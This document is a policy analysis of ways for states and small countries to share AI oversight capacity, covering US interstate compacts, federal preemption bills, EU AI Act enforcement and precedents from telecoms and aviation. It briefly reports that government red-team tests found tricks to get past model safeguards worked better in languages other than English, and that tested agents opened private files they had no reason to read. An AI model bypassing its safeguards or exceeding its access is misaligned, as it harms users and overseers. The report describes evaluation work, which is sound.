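Every Vote Equal quotes a 2003 statement by the Council of State Governments that a state cannot leave a compact on its own unless the compact allows it. A later case showed that this is not true of some compacts. In 1953 New York and New Jersey created the Waterfront Commission to fight organised crime at their port, partly by licensing dock workers. The compact did not say how a member could leave. Most of the port's work later moved to the New Jersey side, and in 2018 New Jersey's legislature voted to withdraw. New York sued to preserve the commission.

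The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for New Jersey in *New York v. New Jersey* (2023). It reasoned that when a contract requires continuing work and sets no end date, either party can normally end it, and that states do not give up their sovereign powers by silence. The Court distinguished compacts that settle a boundary or divide a river, which would be worthless if a state could withdraw.

If a compact doesn't address withdrawal, any member could probably leave at once, because a testing commission does continuing work. This would be dangerous for a commission whose costs are mostly fixed. A notice period would give the remaining members time to find money or cut staff, but a period of many years might deter cautious legislatures from joining.

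A state that stays in a compact but refuses to meet its obligations can have to pay a large sum. A federal court found that Nebraska had acted in bad faith towards its partners in a radioactive waste compact by refusing to license a disposal site, and the state agreed in 2004 to pay $141 million.

### Clauses for an AI compact

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar frontier AI laws, but they do not form a compact because the states made no commitments to one another and each can amend its law alone. It is unclear whether anyone has drafted an interstate compact for AI oversight. *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by former White House adviser David Beier, uses "compact" to mean a division of work between Washington and the states. It does not propose a joint state agency.

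The clauses below are illustrative and are not taken from any bill. They describe a compact for a shared evaluation unit that could operate without Congress's approval.

| Subject | Possible clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Job | The commission tests AI systems and reports measurements. Members decide whether anyone broke the law. | It gains no power over its members, which should satisfy the 1978 test. |
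| Start | The compact takes effect when six states with at least 20 million people have joined. | At the earlier example's prices, the bill would be about 26 cents a resident. |
| Records | The commission can ask any member's courts to order a company to produce records, and can share them with members that will keep them confidential. | A company answers one demand instead of six. |
| Rules | The commission sets testing methods only. A member's statute prevails in any conflict. | This avoids the Colorado problem. |
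| Opt-out | A member has 90 days to reject a method, and must publish its reasons. | Other members can see whether the objection applies to them. |
| Money | Members pay a flat fee plus a charge based on population, under a three-year budget. | Staff need some job security. |
| Leaving | A member gives two years' notice and keeps protecting confidential records after it leaves. | The Waterfront ruling makes silence risky. |
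| Federal law | If a federal law displaces one of the commission's functions, the others continue. | Congress may act while the states are still joining. |

The money clause would be the weakest. Many state constitutions limit a legislature's power to commit future budgets, so a three-year promise may still depend on each new appropriation. The records clause would be the most valuable and probably the hardest to pass, because vendors would oppose it and legislators would have to trust a body in another state with their residents' data.

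### The campaign for one federal standard

Preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower government's, threatens any compact on AI. In November 2025 President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order in December told the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds such as interference with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and states that kept them risked losing some federal broadband money.

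An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state statute. Beier argues that the president needs a clear act of Congress to displace state law, and that Congress has passed none for AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

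That legal argument is strong, but a lawsuit can stop enforcement long before a court settles it. Colorado has had to wait to enforce its AI law while a federal court hears xAI's challenge. A pooled commission with ten members would be a conspicuous target for lawsuits, but the members could share the cost of defending it.

Congress has the clearer power to preempt state law but has struggled to agree on how to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create federal duties, many of them close to California's, for frontier developers, and would bar states for three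 years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

The draft exempted laws of general application and laws on how people offer and use AI after its release, but the line between development and use is unclear. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, predicts that courts would look at what a law does in practice. If a developer could obey a rule only by changing how it trained its models, the rule would probably be preempted, even if the statute mentioned only use.

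Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, draws on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule on the sale of certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses. Under the draft, states could not save a frontier testing rule from preemption by framing it as a condition of sale, and putting the rule in a compact would not help unless Congress had consented to it.

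Bullock expected the draft to displace laws well beyond the frontier statutes, including a Texas law on abusive uses of AI and Colorado's replacement law on automated decisions. Chatbot laws that protect children might or might not survive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one group on the safety side also criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

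### The position in December 2026

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would stop states and local governments from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and agencies that use AI, protect minors, enforce general laws and set rules for their own purchases.

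The summary names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets, even though the word "new" might suggest that laws already in force are exempt. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects to the missing end date and warns that loose drafting could extend the ban to laws protecting patients and consumers.

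On 19 November, three other representatives released an outline of a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act. It would create federal safety duties for frontier developers and let states adopt stronger ones (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors had not finished the bill's text. Under such a law, a state compact could test whether developers met the stronger state standards.

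In early December 2026 no federal statute displaced the state frontier laws, and it was hard to judge whether one would pass. Jung argues that preemption will need a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of government involved, and in July Bullock saw little sign that either party's leaders backed the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Yet Bullock, who had called the June version net-negative, praised the FRONTIER Act as the best AI safety bill introduced in any jurisdiction, according to *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Narrower preemption seems to have won over some supporters of strong rules, which makes a deal more likely than it was in June.

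### Accepting federal rules in advance

The three frontier states have prepared for a federal law by writing equivalence clauses, which let a developer follow a federal standard in place of a state one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a state agency first decides that a federal law, regulation or guidance document is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirement. The developer then files a declaration that it will follow the federal version. Complying with that version satisfies the state duty, and failing to comply breaks state law.

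California and New York accept federal equivalents only for reporting critical safety incidents. Illinois also accepts them for safety frameworks and independent audits.

These clauses reduce duplicate paperwork while preserving state enforcement. They also weaken the case for implied preemption, in which a court finds that a state law conflicts with a federal scheme even though Congress never said so. They would not help against express preemption, because a state cannot keep a duty that Congress has abolished.

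A shared team is well suited to judging equivalence, because all three states would have to compare the same federal text with very similar state requirements. A developer could fairly complain if one state accepted the text and another refused it. One group of analysts could write the comparison, and each agency could make its own decision.

### What a pool could still do

Both Obernolte-Trahan proposals restrict what states can demand of developers, but a pool could still do work that depends on other powers, as the table shows. Some entries are predictions about how courts would read the texts.

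| Pooled work | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI tools before members buy them | Probably survives | Survives |
| Testing hiring software that employers use | Survives for rules on employers, but rules on developers are at risk | Survives |
| Joint cases under general consumer law | Survives | Survives |
| Checking chatbots against child-protection laws | Uncertain if compliance means retraining the model | Survives |
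| Testing released frontier models through ordinary paid access | Survives | Survives |
| Enforcing state audit and reporting duties on frontier developers | Stops for three years | Stops with no end date |

A state pool could still test released models after preemption, because buying access to a chatbot and publishing the results places no duty on its developer. But the pool would lose the power to compel access to unreleased models or internal records, so its tests would come too late to influence a release.

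*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would also create new work for states. It would allow state attorneys general to opt in to receive the independent verifiers' assessments of the largest developers, and to sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. They would have to notify the US attorney general, who could join the case. If the US attorney general sued first, states could not sue the same developer over the same violations. A federal case filed later would pause the state's case.

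Few attorneys general could interpret a verifier's report on a frontier model without technical help. A joint team could read each report once on behalf of all the offices that opted in, compare it with earlier reports and advise which cases were worth bringing. The team would not see some details, because the bill guarantees only federal officials access to unredacted reports. A state could object that a redaction went too far, but a federal official would decide.

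This arrangement would need only a memorandum of the kind attorneys general already use and a budget for perhaps three analysts, not an interstate compact. If the bill passed, it would probably be the cheapest form of frontier AI oversight available to a small state.

### The case for one national regulator

According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors of the June draft wrote that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," and that protection should not depend on where someone lives. Their second argument is about cost. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, promises a uniform standard that prevents a patchwork of state rules. Commercial AI products do face a patchwork, but it is harder to see in frontier regulation, where three similar laws create some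 duplicate paperwork and few conflicting demands.

Bullock makes a better argument, based on capacity. AI may soon create grave risks to national security, and only the federal government could manage them, because it has far more expertise, money and legal authority than any state. Building a competent regulator takes years, so the work should start before a crisis. Bullock points to June 2026, when the Commerce Department, lacking a suitable law, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model.

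Bullock also finds weaknesses in the state laws that a federal agency could fix. No Illinois agency has explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, and xAI complied with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in general terms. The June draft would let federal officials license auditors and set minimum quality standards for safety frameworks.

States could afford a serious frontier team. California, New York and Illinois together have about 72 million people, so a joint team with a budget like that of Britain's AI Security Institute, roughly $80 million a year, would cost them about $1.10 per resident. But they would lack access to classified intelligence, and developers might refuse to hand over unreleased models. Bullock doubts that a New York financial regulator could police California software companies as firmly as the Commerce Department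 could. A compact that included California might narrow that gap, since most of the companies are there.

The states' best reply is that preemption would take effect before the federal system was ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws immediately, while the market of private verifiers it relies on would take years to develop. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The gap would matter more for incident reports than for audits, which do not start in Illinois until 2028. California already collects incident reports, and if it stopped before a federal office was ready, nobody would receive them. Keeping each state duty until the matching federal one is working would solve this with little added burden on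 developers.

States have also been quicker to legislate and experiment. CSIS describes them as laboratories testing different approaches. The June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's law. Bullock fears that broad preemption would freeze the rules at their 2026 level, because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass new ones. A national regulator can also be weak or uninterested. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had shown little public concern about AI safety.

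Beier would have Washington lead on national security, cyberattacks and biological weapons, while states would keep their power over local harms, including through lawsuits for fraud and negligence. This division fits Olson's principle that the people who benefit from a service should pay for it. A compact of willing states is therefore a second-best way to test frontier models, but it makes more sense for hiring, housing and chatbot products.

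Congress could also strengthen a compact instead of replacing it. An Atlantic fisheries commission began in the 1940s with no direct power to enforce its plans. Every Vote Equal explains that in 1986 Congress turned this advisory body into a regulator by telling coastal states to follow its striped bass plan or face a federal ban on catching the fish. A federal AI law could do the same for a state testing commission, for example by requiring vendors to give it access. The fisheries commission had operated for more than 40 years when Congress acted, so states hoping for similar treatment would need a commission with an established record.

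## Pooling between countries

The EU's 27 member states already share an AI law, while American states that want one have to write a compact or wait for Congress. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to countries as different in size as Germany, with about 84 million people, and Malta, with fewer than 600,000, and each has to enforce much of it. A small member therefore needs some technical oversight capacity whether or not it can easily pay for it, and the Act gives it several ways to borrow that capacity from others.

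### One law, 27 enforcers

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants, and makes companies disclose when people are dealing with a machine. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises those models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most systems companies build with them. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model and notes researchers' concern that enforcement will be uneven.

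Every member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products after they go on sale. It can demand a developer's documents and data, order corrections and impose fines.

Because all 27 EU states enforce the same text, one state's decision can take effect in the others. An authority that restricts a risky AI system must notify the Commission and the other states if the problem extends beyond its country's borders. If nobody objects within three months, the other states must restrict the system too. Otherwise, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. The five American states in the hiring example could share measurements but had to reach separate verdicts, whereas Estonia could benefit from a Spanish investigation without running any tests itself. It would still need someone competent to judge whether to object.

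### Experts, laboratories and joint cases

The EU's nearest equivalent to a shared technical team is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms. Their experience includes frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Each EU country has one to three experts on the panel (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Members must have no conflicts of interest with AI companies and must publish a declaration of their interests.

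Most of the panel's work is for the AI Office. If a majority of members suspect that a general-purpose model poses a danger across the EU, they can issue a formal alert, which allows the Office to demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. But Article 69 of the Act lets any member state call on the experts for its own enforcement work.

A state may have to pay for the experts it uses. The original Article 69, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, left the fees to a later regulation that would take into account "the necessity of ensuring effective access to experts for all Member States." A 2026 amendment dropped that wording and set the fees at the rate the Commission itself pays, so Malta pays the same rate as Germany. This is still a good deal for Malta compared with joining a pool, because Malta pays only for the work it orders and not for a share of the pool's fixed costs.

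The panel's weakness is its size. Sixty people, most of whom presumably have other jobs, serve the AI Office and 27 countries. The Commission must help states reach the experts in good time, but the article sets no deadline. An authority also needs at least one technically trained person on staff to write a sensible request and understand the reply.

Article 84 tells the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", in effect reference laboratories, to supply the computers, testing software and experimental staff that advisers do not. Under the EU's general law on product checks, their tasks include testing products at an authority's request and developing new methods. The European Commission's *Recital 152* gives their purpose as reinforcing the capacities of member states. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article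 84*, but the Commission does not appear to have designated a laboratory by early December. These laboratories are the most expensive part of the help the Act promises, and the part small states could least easily replace.

Article 74 of the EU AI Act lets national authorities and the Commission propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more countries. The AI Office coordinates these investigations. Most of the Act's requirements for these systems do not apply yet. A joint investigation of hiring software could look for banned practices today, but the detailed requirements for testing, records and human oversight apply only from December 2027.

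The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a discouraging precedent. It has let privacy regulators run joint operations since May 2018, and they reported none up to the end of 2019. They have since cooperated more closely, but a legal power to investigate together does not give regulators the staff or a reason to use it.

The last shared instrument is the regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a company develops and tests a new AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each state must have one running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required, and several states may set one up together. The Commission can supply tools and advice. Officials in a small state could learn a lot by watching companies test their products, though a sandbox would not help them catch violations by companies that don't take part. A joint sandbox would need only one set of supervisors.

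| Shared help | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts from the scientific panel | In place since June, for a fee |
| Testing laboratory | Required by law, but apparently not yet designated |
| Joint investigations | Allowed, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Joint sandbox | Allowed, with a deadline of August 2027 for each state to have one |

National officials also meet in the European AI Board, which advises and coordinates. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, reports that the agenda for the Board's 17 September meeting includes enforcement priorities, recent incidents and cooperation between market surveillance authorities. The authorities have begun to plan joint work, but they probably won't share a caseload for some time.

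### Late appointments and departing engineers

States had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states. A tracker run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, used a broader measure in June. It counted nine states that had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that approves private certifiers. Another 12 had made partial progress, and six had named neither.

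The position has since improved. Germany's law took effect on 29 July and gave the main role to its Federal Network Agency, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. But the counts are less reliable than they look. The tracker lists Denmark as finished because of a law that took effect in August 2025, while B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had still not named a national supervisor. The Danish law may cover only some of the Act's duties.

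In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems as part of a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, late technical standards and the late creation of national oversight had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

Naming an authority is also much cheaper than staffing one. *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (Riley, 2025) quotes Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft parts of the Act, as saying in May 2025 that "most member states are almost broke". He described countries that already struggled to fund their privacy regulators and were losing technical staff to companies that paid far more. Some governments that could afford enforcement might not want it, because they were investing in the AI companies they would have to police.

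Zenner expected authorities to need at least two to three years to build the necessary capacity. That would take them to mid-2027 at the earliest, shortly before the high-risk duties begin. This is one well-placed person's judgement, not a survey of budgets, but it fits the slow pace of appointments.

One estimate seems to count against a shortage of authorities. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS warns that so many regulators, plus 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, could produce conflicting interpretations. Two thousand authorities would be about 74 per country.

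Most of them are existing product-safety offices, however, and would deal with AI only when it was part of the goods they already check, such as lifts, toys or medical devices. CMS's examples include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. The number shows how widely the EU has spread legal power over AI, but is almost no guide to how many people can test it. The Act lets these offices demand an AI system's source code in some circumstances, but CMS doubts that most of them could interpret it. Such an office will seldom need an AI engineer but will need one quickly when it does, so a shared laboratory would suit it better than employing its own.

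### Malta, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Estonia

Four of the EU's smallest members have a combined population of about 3.6 million. The table gives their position in the Future of Life Institute's June tracker and in an April copy of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, which lists the contact points.

| State | Population | Authorities named by June 2026? | On the Commission's April list? | Bodies protecting fundamental rights |
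|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 0.6 million | Yes | No | 10 |
| Cyprus | 1.0 million | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Luxembourg | 0.7 million | Proposed in a draft law | Yes, provisionally | 3 |
| Estonia | 1.4 million | No | No | 3 |

Cyprus gave every main role to one official, the Commissioner of Communications. Malta chose its Digital Innovation Authority and gave part of the work to its data protection commissioner. Luxembourg's government proposed its data protection commission for the role in December 2024, and the bill was still pending 18 months later.

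Small states were generally no slower than large ones to name authorities. Of the nine states that had named both kinds of authority by June, eight have fewer than 10 million people, and the ninth is Italy. Austria and Belgium, which have far more staff and money than Malta, had appointed none. A small government may find the choice easier because it has fewer agencies competing for the job. Finland and Ireland instead divided the work among many existing regulators, 15 of them in Ireland.

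Paying for tests would be much harder than naming a regulator. Under the earlier illustrative prices, a country that wanted four evaluations a year would pay $3.4 million for its own team, or nearly $6 per person in Malta. If the four states shared a team, and each needed the same three tests and one local test of its own, the bill would be 3.0 + 7 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = $4.5 million, about $1.25 per resident. That is four times what the five imaginary governments would pay per resident, because the same fixed cost is spread over far fewer people. The four would do better to pool with a larger neighbour or use an EU laboratory that served everybody.

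They also have different languages and economies. Estonia might want to test public-service chatbots in Estonian, while Luxembourg would care more about software that its investment funds use. But they all enforce the same Act, so they avoid the hardest disagreement in the American example, which was over what counts as a breach.

### What the Digital Omnibus moves to Brussels

The EU has also dealt with the shortage by taking some work away from national authorities. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, the AI Office's new enforcement powers date from 2 August.

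The original Act gave the AI Office oversight of some systems built by the same company as the general-purpose model inside them. The Omnibus makes the Office the only supervisor in such cases and extends the rule to models and systems made by different companies in the same corporate group. It also puts the Office in charge of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, which EU law defines as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

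| AI system | Supervisor of the developer |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that built its underlying model | AI Office |
| A recommendation system inside a very large social network | AI Office |
| Hiring software that a small vendor builds on another company's model | National authority |
| AI in a medical device or a lift | National authority |
| AI that helps to run critical infrastructure | National authority |
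| AI that helps judges decide cases | National authority |

These exceptions apply mainly to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National supervisors also generally keep oversight of AI from banks, police and border agencies. If a product belongs to a very large platform, the AI Office oversees it anyway.

Supervision of one product can still be split. If a large AI developer sells its own hiring tool to an Estonian employer, the AI Office supervises the developer and Estonia supervises the employer. This division makes sense because the developer's testing is the same everywhere but the employer's records and cut-off score are local.

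A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the Office of breaking the rules can send the Office a reasoned request to act. The Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it refuses. Small states therefore have a right to an answer, but they cannot force an investigation or start their own. The member states limited the Office's powers during the negotiations, while Cyprus, itself a small state, held the presidency of the EU's Council of ministers. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the second Cypriot draft as offering the Commission less flexibility.

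National officials stay involved in the Office's cases. They can carry out inspections in their own country on its behalf, and the Office can borrow national experts if their authority agrees. The Office must warn a country before banning a system from that country's market. Companies must report directly to the Office any serious incidents involving high-risk systems it oversees, and the Office passes the information to the authority where the company has its EU base. Smaller countries where no such companies are based may receive less information.

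The Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and order access to its AI systems. It can also impose fines and recover all its investigation costs from a company that broke the rules. Fines go into the EU budget, so a small authority that spends months preparing evidence for the Office gets no share. National authorities can also recover their costs if their own law allows it, but only after they have found a breach, so they have to pay for the investigation first.

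The AI Office also has a capacity problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40. The AI Office as a whole is larger, but Britain's AI Security Institute has well over twice as many technical staff as either count, even though Britain has only about a sixth of the EU's population.

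The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the Office "adequate resources" without naming a figure. A budget like the British institute's would cost each of the EU's 450 million residents about 18 cents a year, so a lack of money would not justify underfunding the Office. The Commission would still have to compete for engineers, however, and until it hires more of them, centralisation may just move delays from capitals such as Valletta and Tallinn to Brussels.

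### On-call experts for privacy regulators

In 2022 the European Data Protection Board, through which Europe's privacy regulators cooperate, opened a Support Pool of Experts to help them investigate cases and enforce the GDPR. A national regulator proposes a project, and the board finds and pays a specialist from the pool, so the regulator does not have to hire anyone.

At least five of the published reports concern AI, and four national regulators requested them.

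| Regulator | What the expert produced |
|---|---|
| Spain | A checklist for auditing AI systems |
| Germany | A report on measuring bias and respecting people's data rights in complex algorithms |
| Croatia | A guide to privacy risks in large language models |
| Greece | Two training courses, one for lawyers and one for technical staff |

These five are only part of the programme, which has also produced software that helps regulators check whether websites track visitors unlawfully. The software is free and open source, so every regulator in Europe and the companies they regulate can use it.

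Croatia, with under four million people, received a guide that larger neighbours also use. In a normal pool, the members would have had to decide whether Croatia should pay for the benefit to its neighbours. Here the common budget covers the cost, which removes the free-rider problem and the need to bargain over fees.

All of these projects produced tools, guidance or training, and none tested a named company's product and then defended the result in a contested case. Part of the reason may be that regulators don't publish such work, since experts who help with live investigations normally do so in private. On-call experts are also better suited to short projects, because a specialist can write a good checklist from another country in a few months but is less likely to stay available through years of litigation.

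The board's reports carry a notice that the views are the expert's and not necessarily the board's. The AI Act's panel will need the same separation, because an adviser's opinion on a chatbot might otherwise look like an official ruling. The panel's fee could also change how countries use it. The privacy pool takes up a regulator's staff time but charges no fee, so regulators can propose speculative work. When each request costs money, a poor authority is likely to ask for help only after a case has become urgent, and may never commission the general tools that would help everyone.

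### Telecommunications in the Eastern Caribbean

Pooling can also last for decades among states much smaller than Malta. Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines together have about half a million people. In 2000 they signed a treaty creating the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL), probably the world's first regional telecommunications regulator. Their immediate problem was Cable & Wireless, a British company that held a monopoly on most of their phone services and had far more engineers and lawyers than any of their governments.

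ECTEL's small staff, based in St Lucia, includes engineers, economists and lawyers. When a company applies for a major licence, the national commission in that country passes the application to ECTEL, which examines it and makes a recommendation. The national government then grants or refuses the licence. ECTEL also drafts model laws and plans the use of radio frequencies, while national commissions deal with local companies and complaints. A council of ministers from the five countries sets general policy.

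A World Bank project helped to pay for the reform. Since then, ECTEL's money has come mainly from the fees that phone companies and other users pay for radio frequencies. These fees have proved much steadier than annual contributions from five small treasuries, and companies cannot avoid them by declining to cooperate, because they need the frequencies.

The five countries negotiated an end to the monopoly together. New mobile companies entered, and international calls became much cheaper. Technology was lowering prices almost everywhere at the time, so ECTEL does not deserve all the credit. The islands also lost some competition when Cable & Wireless bought its rival Columbus in 2015. The better evidence for pooling is that ECTEL has lasted a quarter of a century while each member has kept the final decision.

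That arrangement has been slow. ECTEL drafted a new law for all five countries, but each country's parliament had to pass it, and they have taken it up at different times. Rules for phone networks can withstand this kind of delay better than rules for AI products.

An AI version of ECTEL could copy its division of work quite easily. A regional team would evaluate a chatbot that several governments wanted to buy, and each government would decide whether to sign the contract. It could not copy ECTEL's funding from licence and radio frequency fees, because an AI company needs neither to offer a chatbot in Grenada. Caribbean governments would have to pay for the team themselves or attach fees to public contracts. With a market of half a million people, they would also have little power to make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

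### Travelling inspectors in the Pacific

The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), based in Vanuatu, lends out technical staff. A 2004 treaty set it up for island states that need qualified inspectors but have too few aircraft to employ them full time. Its members range from Papua New Guinea, with more than 10 million people, to Niue, with fewer than 2,000.

A PASO inspector visits a country, examines an airline's maintenance records or an airport's security, and reports to the national aviation authority, which issues or refuses the certificate. PASO also trains local staff and helps them write regulations. In the five-state example, an engineer would similarly spend two weeks with State A's labour department, examine the hiring software under that state's legal powers and leave the case file there. This avoids some of the confidentiality problems of sending a company's records abroad.

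PASO has had much more trouble with money than ECTEL. A development loan covered its start-up costs, and it was then supposed to support itself by charging members for inspections. Members bought fewer inspections than planned, and some paid late. Inspectors and flights between islands thousands of kilometres apart are also expensive. In 2013 the World Bank gave a grant of about $2 million to reform the organisation, which still depends on support from outside the region for part of its work.

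PASO runs short of money because it has to keep inspectors available all year, whether or not anyone orders a visit. The AI team in the earlier example would run short for the same reason if it relied on a charge for each test. Pay-per-use works for the EU's scientific panel because the Commission already pays to run the panel, but per-use fees would not cover the cost of a laboratory.

Aviation is also a favourable case for sharing inspectors. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets worldwide standards, and a state that does not enforce them may lose its air links because other countries can refuse its flights. Countries face no similar penalty for failing to check hiring software, so governments would probably buy even fewer AI inspections than the Pacific states bought from PASO.

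### Joint tests in ten languages

Governments with AI safety institutes or similar bodies have been testing models together since 2024. Their network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began in San Francisco that November with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name better describes its work, which is about how to test models and has no legal effect on developers. The study of middle-power jurisdictions found that almost none of the institutes could punish a company.

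| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Britain, Singapore and the United States | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and several languages |
| Published in 2025 | Nine members, without the United States | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 on harmful requests in ten languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine members | AI agents on data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks |

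The first exercise showed that testers can easily disagree about the same model, because small differences in the wording of a question or the number of attempts changed the results. This matters for any pool that plans to reuse reports, since a second team may fail to reproduce a finding even when both teams worked carefully.

Singapore led the language exercise. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts to test the models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. An AI system graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked them.

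The models' safeguards were often slightly weaker outside English, and tricks to get around them worked better than plain harmful requests. The automated grader was also less reliable in some languages, so a tester who relied on it alone could have rated a model safer than human reviewers did. Literal translation also caused errors, because a request that sounds criminal in one country may mean little in another. Because Kenya took part, the exercise covered Kiswahili, a language with tens of millions of speakers that commercial testing often neglects.

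The list still leaves out Estonian, Maltese and hundreds of other languages. Estonia could fill its own gap with modest effort. The 6,000 prompts average about 670 for each of the nine languages other than English. If Estonian officials translated that many and put them to two models, they would have about 1,300 answers to grade. Grading them at two minutes each would take one person about 45 hours, plus the time for translation. No amount of sharing with Germany would save much of this work, because somebody who reads Estonian has to do it.

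The exercise on agents was harder to grade because an agent can complete a task correctly after reading private files it had no reason to open. Testers therefore had to examine each step as well as the final result. Settings such as the number of attempts could also change how dangerous an agent appeared in the cybersecurity tests. Institutes can learn from each other about such choices without exchanging any company's secrets.

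Countries outside the network can read the reports, copy the methods, and run Inspect, the free testing software from Britain's institute, on any model they can buy access to. This does not give them early access to unreleased models or a say in what the network tests next. Members did not gain early access through the three exercises either, because those used models that were already available. A small state gains most if it mainly needs to know whether a released chatbot behaves safely in its own language.

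### What smaller states have proposed

Small states have been asking for shared help. Singapore and Rwanda published an AI playbook for small states in 2024, as part of a digital forum for such countries. The playbook collects examples of policies and projects, much as the GovAI Coalition does for cities, but does not provide testers. In October 2025 Southeast Asian leaders agreed to set up an ASEAN AI safety network proposed by Malaysia. Singapore, the region's most experienced tester, could contribute methods and staff that Laos or Brunei would struggle to develop. But ASEAN normally works by consensus and its members have very different views of regulation, so shared research and training seem more likely than joint enforcement.

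In 2026, Finland and Norway proposed the most ambitious plan, an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk reports that 20 other countries had signed the initiative by early October and that the EU backed it, while the US government opposed international regulation. Talks were also under way in the G7. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, pledged to keep seeking an agreement and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

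Finland and Norway together have about 11 million people. Funding a body the size of Britain's institute on their own would cost them roughly $7 per resident a year, so they need the other signatories for money as well as political weight. Those signatories would also have to decide whether the body would only study published models or could inspect developers. Monitoring public information costs little and requires no permission, but inspecting an unreleased model would require the consent of its developer or the help of the country where the developer is based, usually the United States.

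## Control, exit and local accountability

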